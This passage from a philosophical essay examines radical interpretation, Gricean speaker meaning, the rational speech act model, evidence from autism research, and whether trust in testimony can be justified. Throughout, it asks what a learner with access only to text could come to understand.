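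The test that exposed Roxanne's reasoning about her petrol gauge shows that an interpreter can learn in this way whether a particular remark is true, but not whether speakers are mostly right. The villager's fourth remark, for example, could have turned out true or false, and it turned out false. But if a speaker's remarks seem mostly false, Davidson's interpreter will change the meanings until most of them come out true, or else decide that the noises are not speech. Neither result could count against the assumption that speakers are mostly right, so success in interpreting people is no evidence for it. Showing that speakers in general are reliable therefore requires an argument that charity is a condition of meaning. C. A. J. Coady used Davidson in this way to defend trust in testimony.

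The interpretation that charity produces also depends on who applies it. Lewis himself raises the objection that what Karl ought to believe is "only our opinion", and replies by asking whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold. That is a fair reply to someone who wants a neutral judge, but Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek point out that three interpreters with different beliefs, desires and evidence will interpret the same person in three ways. Lewis's improved version reduces the disagreement because it is based on what Karl should believe given his own evidence, but it also requires the interpreter to know what that evidence was.

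### How much stays open

Davidson accepted that several interpretations of a speaker may be equally good, but he thought this was harmless. He took the interpretations to differ only superficially, like 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, which are two ways of stating the same temperature. The comparison is plausible for rabbits and rabbit parts, since the two translations make the same sentences true. It is much less plausible if the villager expects a dog on one interpretation but not on another. Critics including Ian Hacking and William Child doubted that the indeterminacy in Davidson's theory is as superficial as he suggested.

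Lewis conceded that truth conditions for whole sentences don't fix the meanings of the words in them, and that when no interpretation fits every constraint, several compromises may be equally good. His example of the second case was the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could satisfy all the constraints perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes, wants or says. If anyone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he wrote, they would have proved that some constraints were still missing. He openly called this position a "credo", and nobody can test it if constraints can be added whenever the existing ones allow conflicting interpretations.

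Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, ask whether the constraints can determine what a person, Karla, believes, desires and means. They assume that there is a fact about this. If the physical facts settle it, the constraints must rule out every wrong interpretation, and the interpreter must be able to apply them without already knowing something about Karla's mind. They think the interpreter can't start with charity, because working out what Karla should conclude from her evidence requires knowing what she took the evidence to be and what she believed before. The interpreter is left with Karla's choices, and so has to start with decision theory.

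In decision theory, a rational agent prefers the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker showed that if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, some set of probabilities and utilities would produce exactly those preferences. Lewis and Davidson admired this result. It seems to offer a way into the circle, by inferring Karla's preferences from her choices, and her beliefs and desires from her preferences. In his later work, Davidson made it the first stage of interpretation. His interpreter observes which of two sentences a speaker would rather have true, and works out from many such choices which sentences she holds true.

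Preferences in Jeffrey's theory fix only the product of probability and utility, and different pairs of numbers can have the same product. Suppose Karla is waiting to hear about her salary, and we can interpret her in two ways.

| | Pay rise | No change | Pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, first interpretation | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Utility, first interpretation | 2 | 0 | −6 |
| Probability, second interpretation | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
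| Utility, second interpretation | 6 | 0 | −2 |

The products are 0.75, 0 and −0.75 in both cases. The value of a less specific piece of news, such as "no pay cut", is the sum of the products for the outcomes it allows, divided by their total probability. That gives about 0.86 on the first interpretation and 1.2 on the second, which puts "no pay cut" between "no change" and "pay rise" on both. The two interpretations rank every piece of news about Karla's salary in the same order. But on the first she thinks a rise is three times as likely as a cut, and on the second she thinks a cut is three times as likely as a rise. An interpreter can't work out from her preferences which of these she believes.

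For Davidson, the problem affects even step 1. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe two sentences that have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 on one assignment, and 0.4 and 0.6 on another that fits the same preferences. If holding a sentence true requires giving it a probability above one half, the interpreter doesn't know which of the two Karla holds true, and so has no settled data to apply charity to.

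Decision theorists know several ways to get a unique answer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that an interpreter can use none of them. Leonard Savage's theory has stronger axioms, but they require preferences about impossible acts. Even a weakened version requires an act with the same outcome whether a meteorite kills everyone or humanity lasts another 200,000 years. James Joyce adds facts about which of two things Karla thinks more likely, but these are among the facts the interpreter is trying to find. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, then white wine" and "if it's beef, then beer", but no choice Karla could make at dinner would reveal which she prefers. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson don't claim to have shown that no decision theory could succeed, but they call the prospect of finding one that does bleak.

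Elliott replies in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis never claimed that preferences alone determine beliefs and desires, so Lewis doesn't need a theorem that derives them from preferences. On Elliott's reading, a belief is an inner state that people identify by its typical causes and effects, and evidence matters as much as choice. If Karla has just read that her employer lost its largest customer, the second interpretation becomes more likely, even though her ranking of the possible news is the same under both. What she would have done after reading something else also matters, just as a man who never sees a clown can still be afraid of clowns because he would run if he saw one.

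Elliott also attacks the step from choices to preferences. Karl is cycling and sees another cyclist coming towards him in the wrong lane. He would most like to change lanes. His second choice is to carry on and let the other rider move, and his last is to stop. To test whether he prefers carrying on to stopping, one might take away the option of changing lanes and see what he does. But if Karl finds that he can't change lanes, he may suspect that the other rider can't either, and stop. Taking away the option gives him new evidence, so his choice no longer shows what he preferred before.

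Hattiangadi and Stefánsson had already objected that an interpreter can't use Karla's evidence without knowing how she understood it. Elliott replies that nobody has to know this first. In his account of Lewis, experiences, beliefs, desires and options all constrain one another, and sensory input and bodily behaviour constrain the whole system. This is joint inference with more unknowns and more equations, which answers the charge of circularity but doesn't show that the equations have only one solution. Elliott reports that Lewis himself expected the causal roles of beliefs and desires to leave their content badly underdetermined, and that he added a presumption against unintelligible ones, such as a basic craving for a saucer of mud. Lewis only sketched these further principles, and Elliott doesn't claim to complete them.

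Hattiangadi and Stefánsson have a strong case against any interpreter who relies on choices alone, and a weaker one against Lewis. Their argument applies more to Davidson than to Lewis, because Davidson's later procedure begins with preferences among sentences. *Meaning, Truth and Interpretation* also concludes, on different grounds, that the radical interpreter has too little data to reach the goal Davidson set.

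### What the interpreter can see

Lewis escapes the objection by giving his interpreter more evidence, mostly of a kind that text doesn't contain. His interpreter knows what light has entered Karl's eyes since birth. Quine's linguist has less evidence, but can watch the rabbit and ask questions. Davidson's interpreter can look at the hillside and see that the animal is a goat.

A text-only learner would have only the villager's remarks: "Miro dol. Miro kep. Sana dol. Sana kep." It could notice that two of the words come first and two come second, but it could not tell whether "miro" means goat and "sana" dog or the other way round, or whether the remarks are about rivers that rise and fall. It also could not detect the mistake in the fourth remark, because it has never seen the hillside that the remark describes.

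The learner would also have trouble applying charity. Davidson's interpreter applies it by comparing what the villager says with what he sees. A learner that starts with only the remarks has no view of its own about what was on the hillside, so assuming that the villager is right doesn't yet give it any particular meaning for "sana". Quine observed that the more firmly a sentence is tied to what speakers see and hear, the less its possible translations can differ, but a text-only learner can tie sentences only to other sentences.

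## Inferring what a writer intended

Someone who knows English still has to work out which bridge the note on the tree is about, and whether walkers may cross it. Many philosophers and linguists think readers settle such questions by inferring what the writer intended. If so, a text-only learner would still need some knowledge of minds after learning the language.

### Grice on meaning something

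In *Meaning* (1957), Paul Grice contrasted the spots that mean measles with the three rings on a bus bell that mean the bus is full. If the patient doesn't have measles, the spots never meant measles, but if the bus has empty seats, the rings still meant that it was full and the conductor made a mistake. Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and the second nonnatural, and asked what a person has to do to mean something nonnaturally.

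Grice first considered whether meaning something requires only the intention that someone believe it. A person who leaves another man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder intends the detective to suspect that man, but doesn't mean by the handkerchief that the man is the murderer. Grice therefore added that the speaker must intend the audience to recognise this intention. Herod meets both conditions when he presents Salome with the head of St John the Baptist, since he wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this. Yet Grice thought Herod was openly letting her know that John was dead, which is different from telling her.

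To find the difference, Grice imagined informing Mr X that Mr Y has been too familiar with Mrs X. A photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he came across it by accident. A drawing would do so only if he took it as an attempt to inform him and not as a doodle. *Grice on Meaning* lists the resulting conditions for a statement as three intentions of the speaker:

1. The audience should believe something.
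2. The audience should recognise that the speaker intends this.
3. The audience should come to believe it by means of this recognition.

A note on a tree works like the drawing. The words "The bridge is closed" turn a walker back only if the walker thinks that someone wrote them to inform passers-by, whereas a barrier across the bridge would do so whatever anyone intended. A walker who found the same words on a page from a handwriting lesson would learn nothing about a bridge.

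Only the writer's immediate intention counts towards the meaning. If a farmer writes "The bridge is closed" so that hikers will go home, the note means only that the bridge is closed. A reader can therefore understand the note without guessing the farmer's motive, though the motive matters when deciding whether to believe him.

Grice made only brief remarks about how an audience discovers a speaker's intention. According to Grice, people assume that a speaker intends what the words normally convey unless they have a good reason to think otherwise. When in doubt, they look at the context. For example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. On this account, ordinary reading seems much less demanding than the three intentions suggest, because a reader who knows normal usage already has a good first guess.

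But Grice also proposed, as a first attempt, to explain normal usage by what people generally intend when they use an expression. Intentions could therefore give words their meaning even though readers use the usual meaning of the words to work out the intention. His analysis gives more support to the constitutive claim that meaning depends on minds than to the psychological claim that readers have to think about minds.

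### What people convey without saying it

In later work Grice turned to implicatures, which are what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of the words. Suppose a mother asks "Did you do all of your homework?" and her son answers "I did some of it." She concludes that he didn't do all of it, although his answer would be literally true if he had. If she spelled out her reasoning, it would be that a cooperative person who had done all of it would have said so, that he knows how much he did, and that he has done nothing to stop her from drawing that conclusion.

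A speaker can cancel an implicature. The boy could add "in fact, I did all of it" without contradicting himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes a speaker who adds that he doesn't mean to imply doubt about whether he sees something red. Grice required that a hearer be able to work out an implicature by argument, but he allowed that people may grasp it intuitively.

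Grice seems to have thought that hearers get the explicit part of a message mostly by decoding and need inference only for what the speaker implies. Sperber and Wilson hold that hearers also need inference for the explicit part. For example, "They gave him life" could be about a judge or a team of surgeons, and "The road is flat" could be accurate enough for a cyclist but not for an engineer.

Sperber and Wilson also argue that the usual way of inferring intentions is too weak for language. When a man walks towards a kettle, an observer can ask what he might want there, and only a few answers are plausible. A speaker mainly wants the hearer to recognise what she means, and she could mean almost anything. So they propose a special procedure for understanding communication, based on relevance. They define information as more relevant the more it improves someone's beliefs and plans, and less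 relevant the more effort it takes to process. Anyone who speaks to another person asks for attention, and so implies that the utterance is worth attending to. The hearer considers interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first that is relevant enough. The walker by the river probably stops at the interpretation that the bridge ahead is closed to people on foot.

The procedure works because speakers and hearers resemble each other. In one of Sperber and Wilson's examples, Peter and Mary are walking in a park when Peter sees John, who moved to Australia three months earlier. Peter predicts that Mary will notice John, remember the move and wonder why he is back. He can do this because the same things tend to seem relevant to both of them. A machine that learned only from text might generate quite different interpretations first, and it would have to learn from the text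 which ones occur to people first.

### The same words from different speakers

A speaker model is a set of assumptions, explicit or implicit, about how people choose their words given what they believe and want. In 2012 Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned Grice's kind of reasoning into a calculation, the rational speech act model. *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework* sets it out with an imaginary literal listener, who knows only what words mean, a speaker who chooses words that would lead this listener to the truth, and a pragmatic listener, who works back from the words to the facts:

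- Literal listener: L₀(s | u) ∝ T(u, s) × P(s)
- Speaker: S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × (ln L₀(s | u) − C(u)))
- Pragmatic listener: L₁(s | u) ∝ S₁(u | s) × P(s)

Here *s* is a possible state of the world and *u* is an utterance. P(s) is how likely the listener thought *s* was before hearing *u*, and T(u, s) is 1 if *u* is true in *s* and 0 if it is false. C(u) is a penalty on the utterance, for example for its length. α is how strongly the speaker prefers the most useful words. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so at each step one scales the results to add up to 1.

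Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that Alex ate all of the biscuits or only some. The speaker can say "Alex ate some" or "Alex ate all", with no penalty for either, and α is 1. "Some" is true in both cases, so a literal listener who hears it gives "not all" a probability of 0.5. If Alex ate them all, the literal listener would give the truth a probability of 1 after "all" and 0.5 after "some", so the speaker is twice as likely to say "all" (2/3) as "some" (1/3). If Alex left some, only "some" is true, and the speaker always says it. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore gives "not all" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3), which is 0.75.

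A listener with a different speaker model gets a different answer from the same word.

| What the listener assumes about the speaker | Chance of "some" if Alex ate all | Probability of "not all" after "some" |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know whether Alex ate all, and says "some" either way | 1 | 0.50 |
| Picks any true sentence at random | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| Tries to be informative (α = 1) | 1/3 | 0.75 |
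| Tries harder to be informative (α = 2) | 1/5 | 0.83 |

The answer also depends on what else could have happened and how likely it was. *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) uses an example with four cookies, of which Alex may have eaten any number from none to four. After hearing "some", the literal listener thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that Alex ate all four, and the pragmatic listener about 6 per cent. If Alex usually empties the plate, the pragmatic listener may still think that Alex probably ate them all. Degen reports preliminary evidence that such expectations affect people's understanding of "some" less than the model predicts.

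A text-only learner can't find the right row of the table by counting words. Suppose two-thirds of the reports it reads contain "some" and one-third contain "all". These proportions would arise if people finished their biscuits half the time and speakers were informative with α = 1, or if people finished two-thirds of the time and speakers picked true sentences at random. After "some", the probability of "not all" is 0.75 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Someone who could see the plates would soon know which case was right. Longer texts might also help, since a writer who says "some" may later mention an empty plate.

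The model also assumes the word meanings that Davidson's interpreter has to find out. And its literal listener is rather artificial. It exists to stop a regress that *Exploring the Rational Speech Act framework* describes, in which the hearer has to work out why the speaker chose the words, and the speaker chose them by anticipating the hearer. Degen calls the literal listener a "dummy" component and notes that modellers don't claim such people exist. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects that Grice's reasoning has no useful place for such a listener, and that a speaker who plans for one is naive. This is a good objection to the model as a description of what people think, but what a listener should conclude from "some" depends on when speakers say it, regardless of how they choose it.

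### Understanding without thinking about the writer

Millikan, who likens testimony to eyesight, and Tyler Burge both hold that a hearer usually understands a speaker directly, without first having to form a belief about what the speaker intends. Burge, in *Content Preservation* (1993), compares understanding to memory. A mathematician halfway through a long proof relies on remembering the earlier lines, but "my memory is reliable" is not a step in the proof. Memory only keeps the earlier lines available. Burge thinks that understanding passes content from one person to another in a similar way, and that people have a right to believe what they are told unless there is reason for doubt.

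The speed of reading doesn't rule out inference, because Sperber and Wilson also describe interpretation as fast and unconscious. They point out that even if grammar determined much more of the meaning, someone would still have to choose between the meanings it allows. A defender of direct understanding can reply that seeing also involves choosing, for instance between a dark patch and a shadow, and requires no premises about minds. The question is then whether readers use information about the writer in particular to make their choice.

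Geurts, Kissine and van Tiel (2019), in *Pragmatic reasoning in autism*, think that inferring what someone meant often doesn't require a theory of mind. If someone says that her car "committed suicide" on the motorway, the literal meaning makes no sense, so the hearer looks for a related meaning that does, such as "broke down". The hearer doesn't need a premise about the speaker's mental state to do this. They also suggest that the main purpose of speech may be to take on social commitments. If Barney promises Betty that he will walk the dog, he is obliged to walk it whatever he privately intended.

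Inferences can also turn into conventions. Most people hear "Can you close the window?" as a request without wondering why anyone would ask about their abilities. On this view, people usually rely on convention and think about the speaker's mind only when something has gone wrong. Even Grice was willing to accept what he called a "dull" answer, that people learned in childhood to talk in these ways and have kept the habit.

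Sperber and Wilson reply that such fixed rules produce too many implicatures. A rule that "some" conveys "not all" gives the wrong result when the speaker saw Alex eat one biscuit and then left the room, because the speaker doesn't know whether Alex ate the rest. Geurts and colleagues themselves assume that people choose their words to suit a purpose. This assumption is already a model of the speaker, although a reader could rely on it without thinking about what a particular writer believes.

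### The argument from autistic speakers

Under Grice's analysis, a speaker intends the hearer to believe something and to recognise that intention. Glüer and Pagin (2003), in *Meaning Theory and Autistic Speakers*, argued that because the theories of Grice and Lewis require such thoughts about thoughts, experiments could refute them. Some autistic people speak a language well enough to count as speakers, yet false-belief tests show that their understanding of what it is to have beliefs is severely impaired. If these people mean what they say, meaning something can't require complicated thoughts about other people's thoughts.

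According to The Grice Club (2011), a blog, a critic named Plug replied that high scores on vocabulary tests are not enough to refute Grice's theory of meaning. Another possible reply is in *Meaning*, where Grice denied that he was filling conversation with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". People can have intentions they never put into words. But this reply helps only if autistic speakers have the intentions in some unspoken form, which Glüer and Pagin doubt.

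What autistic people *understand* matters more for the problem of reading. Geurts and colleagues reason that if all comprehension were mind-reading, autistic people should have trouble with every kind of comprehension, and they review experiments in which autistic people have no trouble with some kinds.

Francesca Happé (1993) asked participants to fill in the missing word in sentences such as "Father was very very cross. He really was a ...", where the answer was "volcano". Autistic participants who failed false-belief tests did worse than those who passed, which suggested that understanding metaphor requires mind-reading. Courtenay Norbury later used a similar task and also measured participants' knowledge of word meanings. Once she accounted for this knowledge, autistic participants understood metaphors as well as the other participants.

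In another experiment, an experimenter and autistic children played with Mr. Potato Head toys while a second experimenter sat with her back to them, reading a magazine. When the first experimenter said "Oh! He has no hat", the children looked for a hat, but almost none did when the second experimenter said it. Geurts and colleagues take such results to show that autistic children can understand indirect requests despite their difficulties with mental states. But the children may have noticed what the second experimenter was attending to, which would be a simple form of mind-reading.

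The results for "some" are mixed. Autistic adults reject "Some dogs are mammals" as often as other people do, which suggests that they take "some" to convey "not all". Hochstein and colleagues tested whether they still do so when the speaker lacks information. A puppet and the participant could see into only two of three boxes, and the puppet said "Some of the boxes have strawberries." When asked whether the third box contained strawberries, autistic participants mostly said no, and were much less likely than others to answer "I don't know". They treated the puppet as if it had seen into all three boxes. Geurts and colleagues offer another explanation, that "not all" comes to mind readily and autistic people find it hard to suppress.

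Autistic people find irony harder. They usually interpret it correctly when they have two interpretations to choose from and the speaker's tone of voice reliably marks the ironic one. Gaétane Deliens and colleagues made the cues unreliable. Participants watched someone respond to the offer of a drink, sometimes ironically, and had to pick the drink that the person really wanted. Kissine (2021) reports in *Autism, constructionism, and nativism* that the autistic participants performed at chance, although they had no difficulty with indirect requests. He concludes that much language use is "egocentric", meaning that people take the interpretation the context suggests to them without adopting anyone else's perspective, but he accepts that a lot of successful communication requires mind-reading.

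In *Pragmatics and mind reading*, Mazzarella and Noveck (2021) defend Sperber and Wilson. They argue that understanding language depends on a specialised kind of mind-reading, which someone can have even if they fail a false-belief test. They say such a person can miss irony because the specialised mechanism also needs information from other kinds of mind-reading to interpret it, such as what the speaker believes. They add that the evidence is less clear-cut than Kissine suggests. Autistic participants who answered "yes" to "Can you move the red circle?" instead of moving it took unusually long to answer, and brain-imaging studies of other people link indirect requests to areas involved in theory of mind.

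Their defence draws on Dan Sperber's description of a "naively optimistic" hearer, who accepts the first interpretation that seems relevant enough and, as Deirdre Wilson put it, "need not represent the speaker's mental states at all". Calling this mind-reading concedes most of the critics' argument. The defence is also hard to test, because the specialised mechanism can explain any success and a lack of information from elsewhere can explain any failure. Mazzarella and Noveck admit that nobody has systematically tested whether autistic people interpret language in the naively optimistic way.

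Philosophers have had a similar dispute about Davidson. Andrews and Radenovic argued that an autistic person they described speaks without interpreting others. *High-functioning autistic speakers as Davidsonian interpreters* replies that their evidence better supports the view that this person does interpret others.

### Which parts of reading need a speaker model

Irony is the strongest case for needing a model of the individual writer, because a reader of something like the Pope note has to tell a joke from a lie or a mistake. The rational speech act model can represent this distinction if the listener also infers the speaker's goals. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, by Goodman and Frank, applies this extension to irony, hyperbole and metaphor.

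Readers also need a speaker model to interpret omissions, because leaving something out is informative only if the writer knew about it and would normally have mentioned it. If a guidebook to a valley mentions no bridge, that is good evidence that there is none, provided the author walked the valley and was writing for walkers. The strawberry experiment shows how a reader can go wrong by relying on a fixed assumption about what writers know.

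People can learn by habit what a hint like "These crisps look lovely" usually leads to. Autistic children understood this hint as a request as often as other children did, though they often couldn't explain why the speaker hadn't asked directly. New hints are harder to understand this way. In an example from Sperber and Wilson, Peter catches Mary's eye and taps the cover of a listings magazine. Tapping a magazine is not a normal part of getting ready to go out, so Mary learns that he wants to go out only by seeing that he intends her to think so.

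Sentences about beliefs require a theory of mind because of their subject. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) showed 100 people animations of a player looking for keys to reach a gem. The participants rated statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1." A model that inferred the player's goals and beliefs from the moves correlated with these ratings at 0.92, while a model that ignored the moves and used only the prior probability of each statement correlated at 0.19. Because the participants were watching the player, the experiment shows how people judge whether such sentences are true. A reader might understand a sentence about beliefs without being able to judge whether it is true.

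Readers may not need to think about the individual writer to understand plain statements, stock requests and familiar metaphors, or to resolve many ambiguities. In an eye-tracking study that Geurts and colleagues describe, people who heard "John stroked the ham..." looked less at a picture of a hammer than people who heard "John chose the ham...", and autistic participants showed this effect as much as others. A text-only learner could pick up the association between stroking and hamsters, and so resolve many ambiguities before it knew anything about writers.

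Such a learner would still take the Pope note literally and believe the bridge is closed. Treating every note as sincere will mislead it only occasionally if sincere notes greatly outnumber sarcastic ones, but to assume that they do, it must already assume something about the people who write notes.

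## Whether trust in what others say can be justified without assuming it

Anyone who assumes that most notes are sincere, or that most writers know what they are talking about, is trusting people they have never met. Since the eighteenth century, philosophers have disagreed about whether such trust needs evidence and, if it does, whether anyone has enough.

### Hume and Reid

In *Of Miracles* (1748), David Hume argued that people trust the testimony of witnesses and historians only because they have found that reports usually match the facts. Experience, he thought, has taught them that memory is fairly dependable, that most people are inclined to tell the truth, and that liars feel ashamed when caught.

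Since trust depends on experience, it should vary with experience. Hume thought people should be suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, are few in number, stand to gain from what they say, or speak hesitantly or too vehemently. He also described an Indian prince who had never seen water freeze and refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume says the prince "reasoned justly", although the reports were true. On this view, people who have seen little of the world will sometimes be right to reject true reports. Someone with no experience of the world has no facts to compare reports with.

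This is reductionism about testimony, and O'Brien (2020), in *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony*, notes that it is the standard reading of Hume.

Thomas Reid replied in 1764 that trust is a "gift of Nature" that comes before experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* quotes his argument that if people learned to trust others by reasoning from experience, they would become more trusting as they grew up. But children are the most trusting, he argued, and they become more careful with experience.

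Reid was probably right that people are born with a tendency to believe what they are told. Graham, in *What's Wrong With Testimony?*, cites experiments suggesting that people are strongly disposed to believe whatever they understand, and need a reason or some effort to suspend judgement. But an inborn tendency can produce false beliefs. James Van Cleve, who defends reductionism, accepts that small children believe nearly everything they are told, but says that their beliefs are justified only in a practical sense. To answer him, Reid's followers have to argue that believing what one is told is a good way to reach the truth, not only that children do it.

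Alvin Plantinga gives the example of a five-year-old whose father tells him that Australia is a large country that takes up a whole continent. The boy believes him without recalling how often his father has been right before. Rudy Hiller thinks that philosophers who draw conclusions from such cases have too simple a picture of inference, and that beliefs of this kind can rest on inference even if nobody goes through the steps. Hume needs some reply of this sort, because hardly anyone reasons about testimony the way he describes.

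### The objection that there is too little evidence

C. A. J. Coady argued in 1992 that Hume's theory makes trust impossible to justify. His argument has four steps:

1. If Hume is right, a person may trust testimony only after finding that reports usually match the facts.
2. Someone who checks a report either learned the relevant facts partly from other people or observed them personally.
3. If they learned the facts from other people, the check already assumes that testimony is reliable.
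4. If they use only their own observations, they have checked too few reports to conclude anything about testimony in general.

In support of step 4, Coady points out that many people have never seen a baby born, and that most have never examined the circulation of the blood or the geography of the world, or made the observations behind the belief that the lights in the sky are immensely distant. Step 3 applies to Hume himself. He writes that a dead man coming to life "has never been observed in any age or country", which he could know only from other people's reports.

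Van Cleve rejects step 4. Over the years he has checked thousands of statements by finding beer in the fridge, or a restroom down the hall, after someone told him where to look. He adds that it matters how many of his checks succeeded, not what share of his beliefs he has checked. Pollsters reason like this when they question a thousand voters out of millions, but they choose voters at random, whereas Van Cleve checked only things he could easily go and see. Jennifer Lackey objects that people who describe events in Greece 2,500 years ago are very different from people who describe ordinary objects in the next room. Checking fridges gives good evidence about statements describing ordinary objects nearby, but very little about statements describing ancient events.

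Some reductionists appeal to human nature instead. People who make false statements risk their reputation, which most people want to keep. But Shogenji (2006), in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*, points out that the same dilemma returns. Much of what anyone knows about human nature and society comes from other people, and one person's own observations may again be too few.

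One can also give up the general claim that testimony is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *global* reductionism, which requires evidence that testimony is reliable in general, from *local* reductionism, which requires evidence about this speaker on this occasion. A woman whose friend says he has a new puppy can go and see it, and after checking several such claims she knows that he tells the truth about pets. Local reductionism works better for friends than for strangers, and most writers are strangers to their readers. A traveller who asks a passer-by for directions in an unfamiliar city knows almost nothing about the passer-by, yet most people would say he is right to follow the directions.

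### The objection that nobody could recognise a report

Coady's other argument begins earlier, before the listener knows what anyone is saying. Leslie Stevenson illustrated it with a lone enquirer who wants to know whether a certain sound means "That is bitter". The enquirer can find out only by noticing that speakers make the sound when they taste things that the enquirer also finds bitter. The argument is then:

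1. Nobody can compare a report with the facts without knowing what the report means.
2. Someone who has only observation to go on can learn what reports mean only by assuming that they are mostly true.
3. Someone who has assumed that reports are mostly true can't go on to offer their truth as a discovery.

If this is right, more evidence would not have helped Hume, because trust has to come before any evidence about testimony. Step 2 is the principle of charity, which Davidson's interpreter uses.

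Coady went further and concluded that testimony must in fact be generally reliable, or nobody could interpret it. In his example, people observing Martians talk could understand their language only if the Martians' words generally fit the world around them. In a counterexample described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Graham imagines people who are honest and understand each other well, but whose perception or memory is so poor that most of their beliefs are false, except those about what is right in front of them. A visitor could learn their words for trees and rain from the occasions when the speakers are right, and then discover that they are wrong about almost everything else.

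Graham's example refutes the claim that anyone who can be understood must be a reliable source. It weakens step 2 less, because the visitor still needs these people to be right about the trees and the rain.

### Trust as a right

If the two objections succeed, it seems that either nobody is justified in believing what others say, or people can be justified in believing it without first having evidence. Non-reductionists choose the second option. They hold that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker unless there is a *defeater*, meaning a reason to think that the statement is false or the speaker unreliable.

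Burge calls his version of this right the Acceptance Principle. He thinks the right is a priori, meaning that its force doesn't come from experience. He argues that an intelligible statement normally comes from a source with rational abilities, and that those abilities are directed at truth.

But a rational speaker can be misinformed, confused or dishonest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Burge's argument would apply just as well in a world where most speakers are unreliable, and it is hard to believe that people there would be entitled to trust one another. Graham used to defend a similar view, but now thinks that trust is justified because people's statements are in fact reliable enough. He suggests they are reliable because parents tell their children the truth, partners in a shared task need accurate information, and liars lose their good reputation. On his account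 a hearer need not know any of this, but it has to be true.

Graham's version would let a learner begin with no evidence about writers, provided that it correctly understood what it read and that most of it was true. The learner could not then treat its own success as proof that writers are reliable, for the same reason that Roxanne can't show that her petrol gauge is reliable by reading it. Neither Graham nor Burge explains how anyone comes to understand the statements. The Acceptance Principle entitles someone who reads English to believe a written statement that the bridge is closed, but it doesn't help a learner that has noticed only that "bridge" and "closed" often occur together.

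Elizabeth Fricker thinks that a right to trust without evidence would be a licence for gullibility. She holds that a hearer must monitor speakers for signs that they are dishonest or don't know what they are talking about. Graham replies that "monitoring" can mean three things:

- having positive reasons to trust the speaker
- taking account of any reasons for doubt that one has
- watching the speaker's manner for signs of a lie

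Non-reductionists reject the first requirement and accept the second. If Barbara says that she broiled three bison for breakfast to annoy her brother, people can doubt her without a theory of testimony. Graham cites research in which people were very poor at detecting lies by watching a speaker's manner. He thinks they seldom notice this because few people lie to them. The studies he cites suggest that most people lie once or twice a day, usually to be polite, and that frequent liars are rare.

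A reader can't watch anyone's manner, so this evidence makes reading look less dangerous by comparison. Some of Hume's warning signs also appear in writing. Writers contradict each other, and whoever writes a hotel's brochure obviously has an interest in praising the hotel. But to use these signs, a reader must understand the text and know something about what people want.

### The alien's diary

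Lackey's case of the diary from another planet is the best-known challenge to non-reductionism. Perrine quotes the full version in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony*. Sam, an ordinary adult, sees an alien drop her diary in a forest. He knows nothing about her kind or her world, but he believes what he reads about tigers on the first page.

Lackey stipulates that Sam is right that the book is a diary, that it is written in English, and that its author is reliable. She still thinks it would be irrational of him to believe what it says, because he can't rule out three possibilities. These aliens may normally deceive one another when they make statements. They may write "Twenglish", a language that looks exactly like English but uses the sign for "not" to affirm things. Or what they call diaries may be what people on Earth call science fiction.

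The three possibilities match three questions a reader has to settle about any text: what the words mean, whether the writer means them, and whether to believe them. Sam settles these easily when he reads a human diary, and Lackey's example shows how much he normally relies on knowing that the author is human.

Some non-reductionists disagree with Lackey about Sam. Christopher Green compares Sam to someone who suddenly finds himself in strange surroundings and sees objects through what looks like a window. The window could be a television screen showing distant objects greatly magnified, yet many philosophers would still allow him to believe what he sees. Green also points to the law of fraud, under which victims can recover their losses even if they had no particular reason to think the swindler reliable, as long as they had no good reason for doubt.

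Perrine agrees with Lackey that Sam doesn't know about the tigers, but denies that this refutes non-reductionism, because he thinks Sam has a defeater. Sam knows he has never dealt with an alien before, and he has learned from a lifetime of testimony how many ways it can go wrong. That experience also gives him reason to dismiss most of these possibilities as too unlikely when the author is human, but not when the author is an alien.

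Perrine tests this diagnosis by changing the story. In one version, Sam finds the book in the forest and doesn't know that an alien wrote it. In another, Sam is four years old and believes he saw an alien like the ones on television, but doesn't know how testimony can go wrong. Perrine thinks Sam knows about the tigers in both versions.

It is odd that the four-year-old can know something from the diary that an adult with the same diary can't, only because the child has never heard of hoaxes. Perrine accepts this and says that standards rise as people learn more about testimony. This is consistent, but it makes knowledge from testimony easiest for those who are worst at telling good testimony from bad. A text-only learner would begin in the child's position and lose this advantage once it had read enough about forgers and novelists.

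### Testing meaning and credibility together

Shogenji defends Hume's view without appealing to a right to trust. He thinks the argument about recognising reports uses "assume" in two senses. The first is to take something to be true, at least until contrary evidence turns up, and someone who assumes in this sense that testimony is reliable can't then claim to have proved it. The second is to adopt something as a hypothesis, as a mathematician does when assuming that there is a largest prime in order to show that there isn't one. An interpreter needs to assume that speakers are credible only in this second, weaker sense.

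The hypothesis to test then combines a proposed meaning, for example that "amer" means bitter, with the claim that speakers' statements are generally credible. If both are true, speakers should tend to say "amer" when they taste things that the interpreter finds bitter. When they do, the evidence supports the two claims together.

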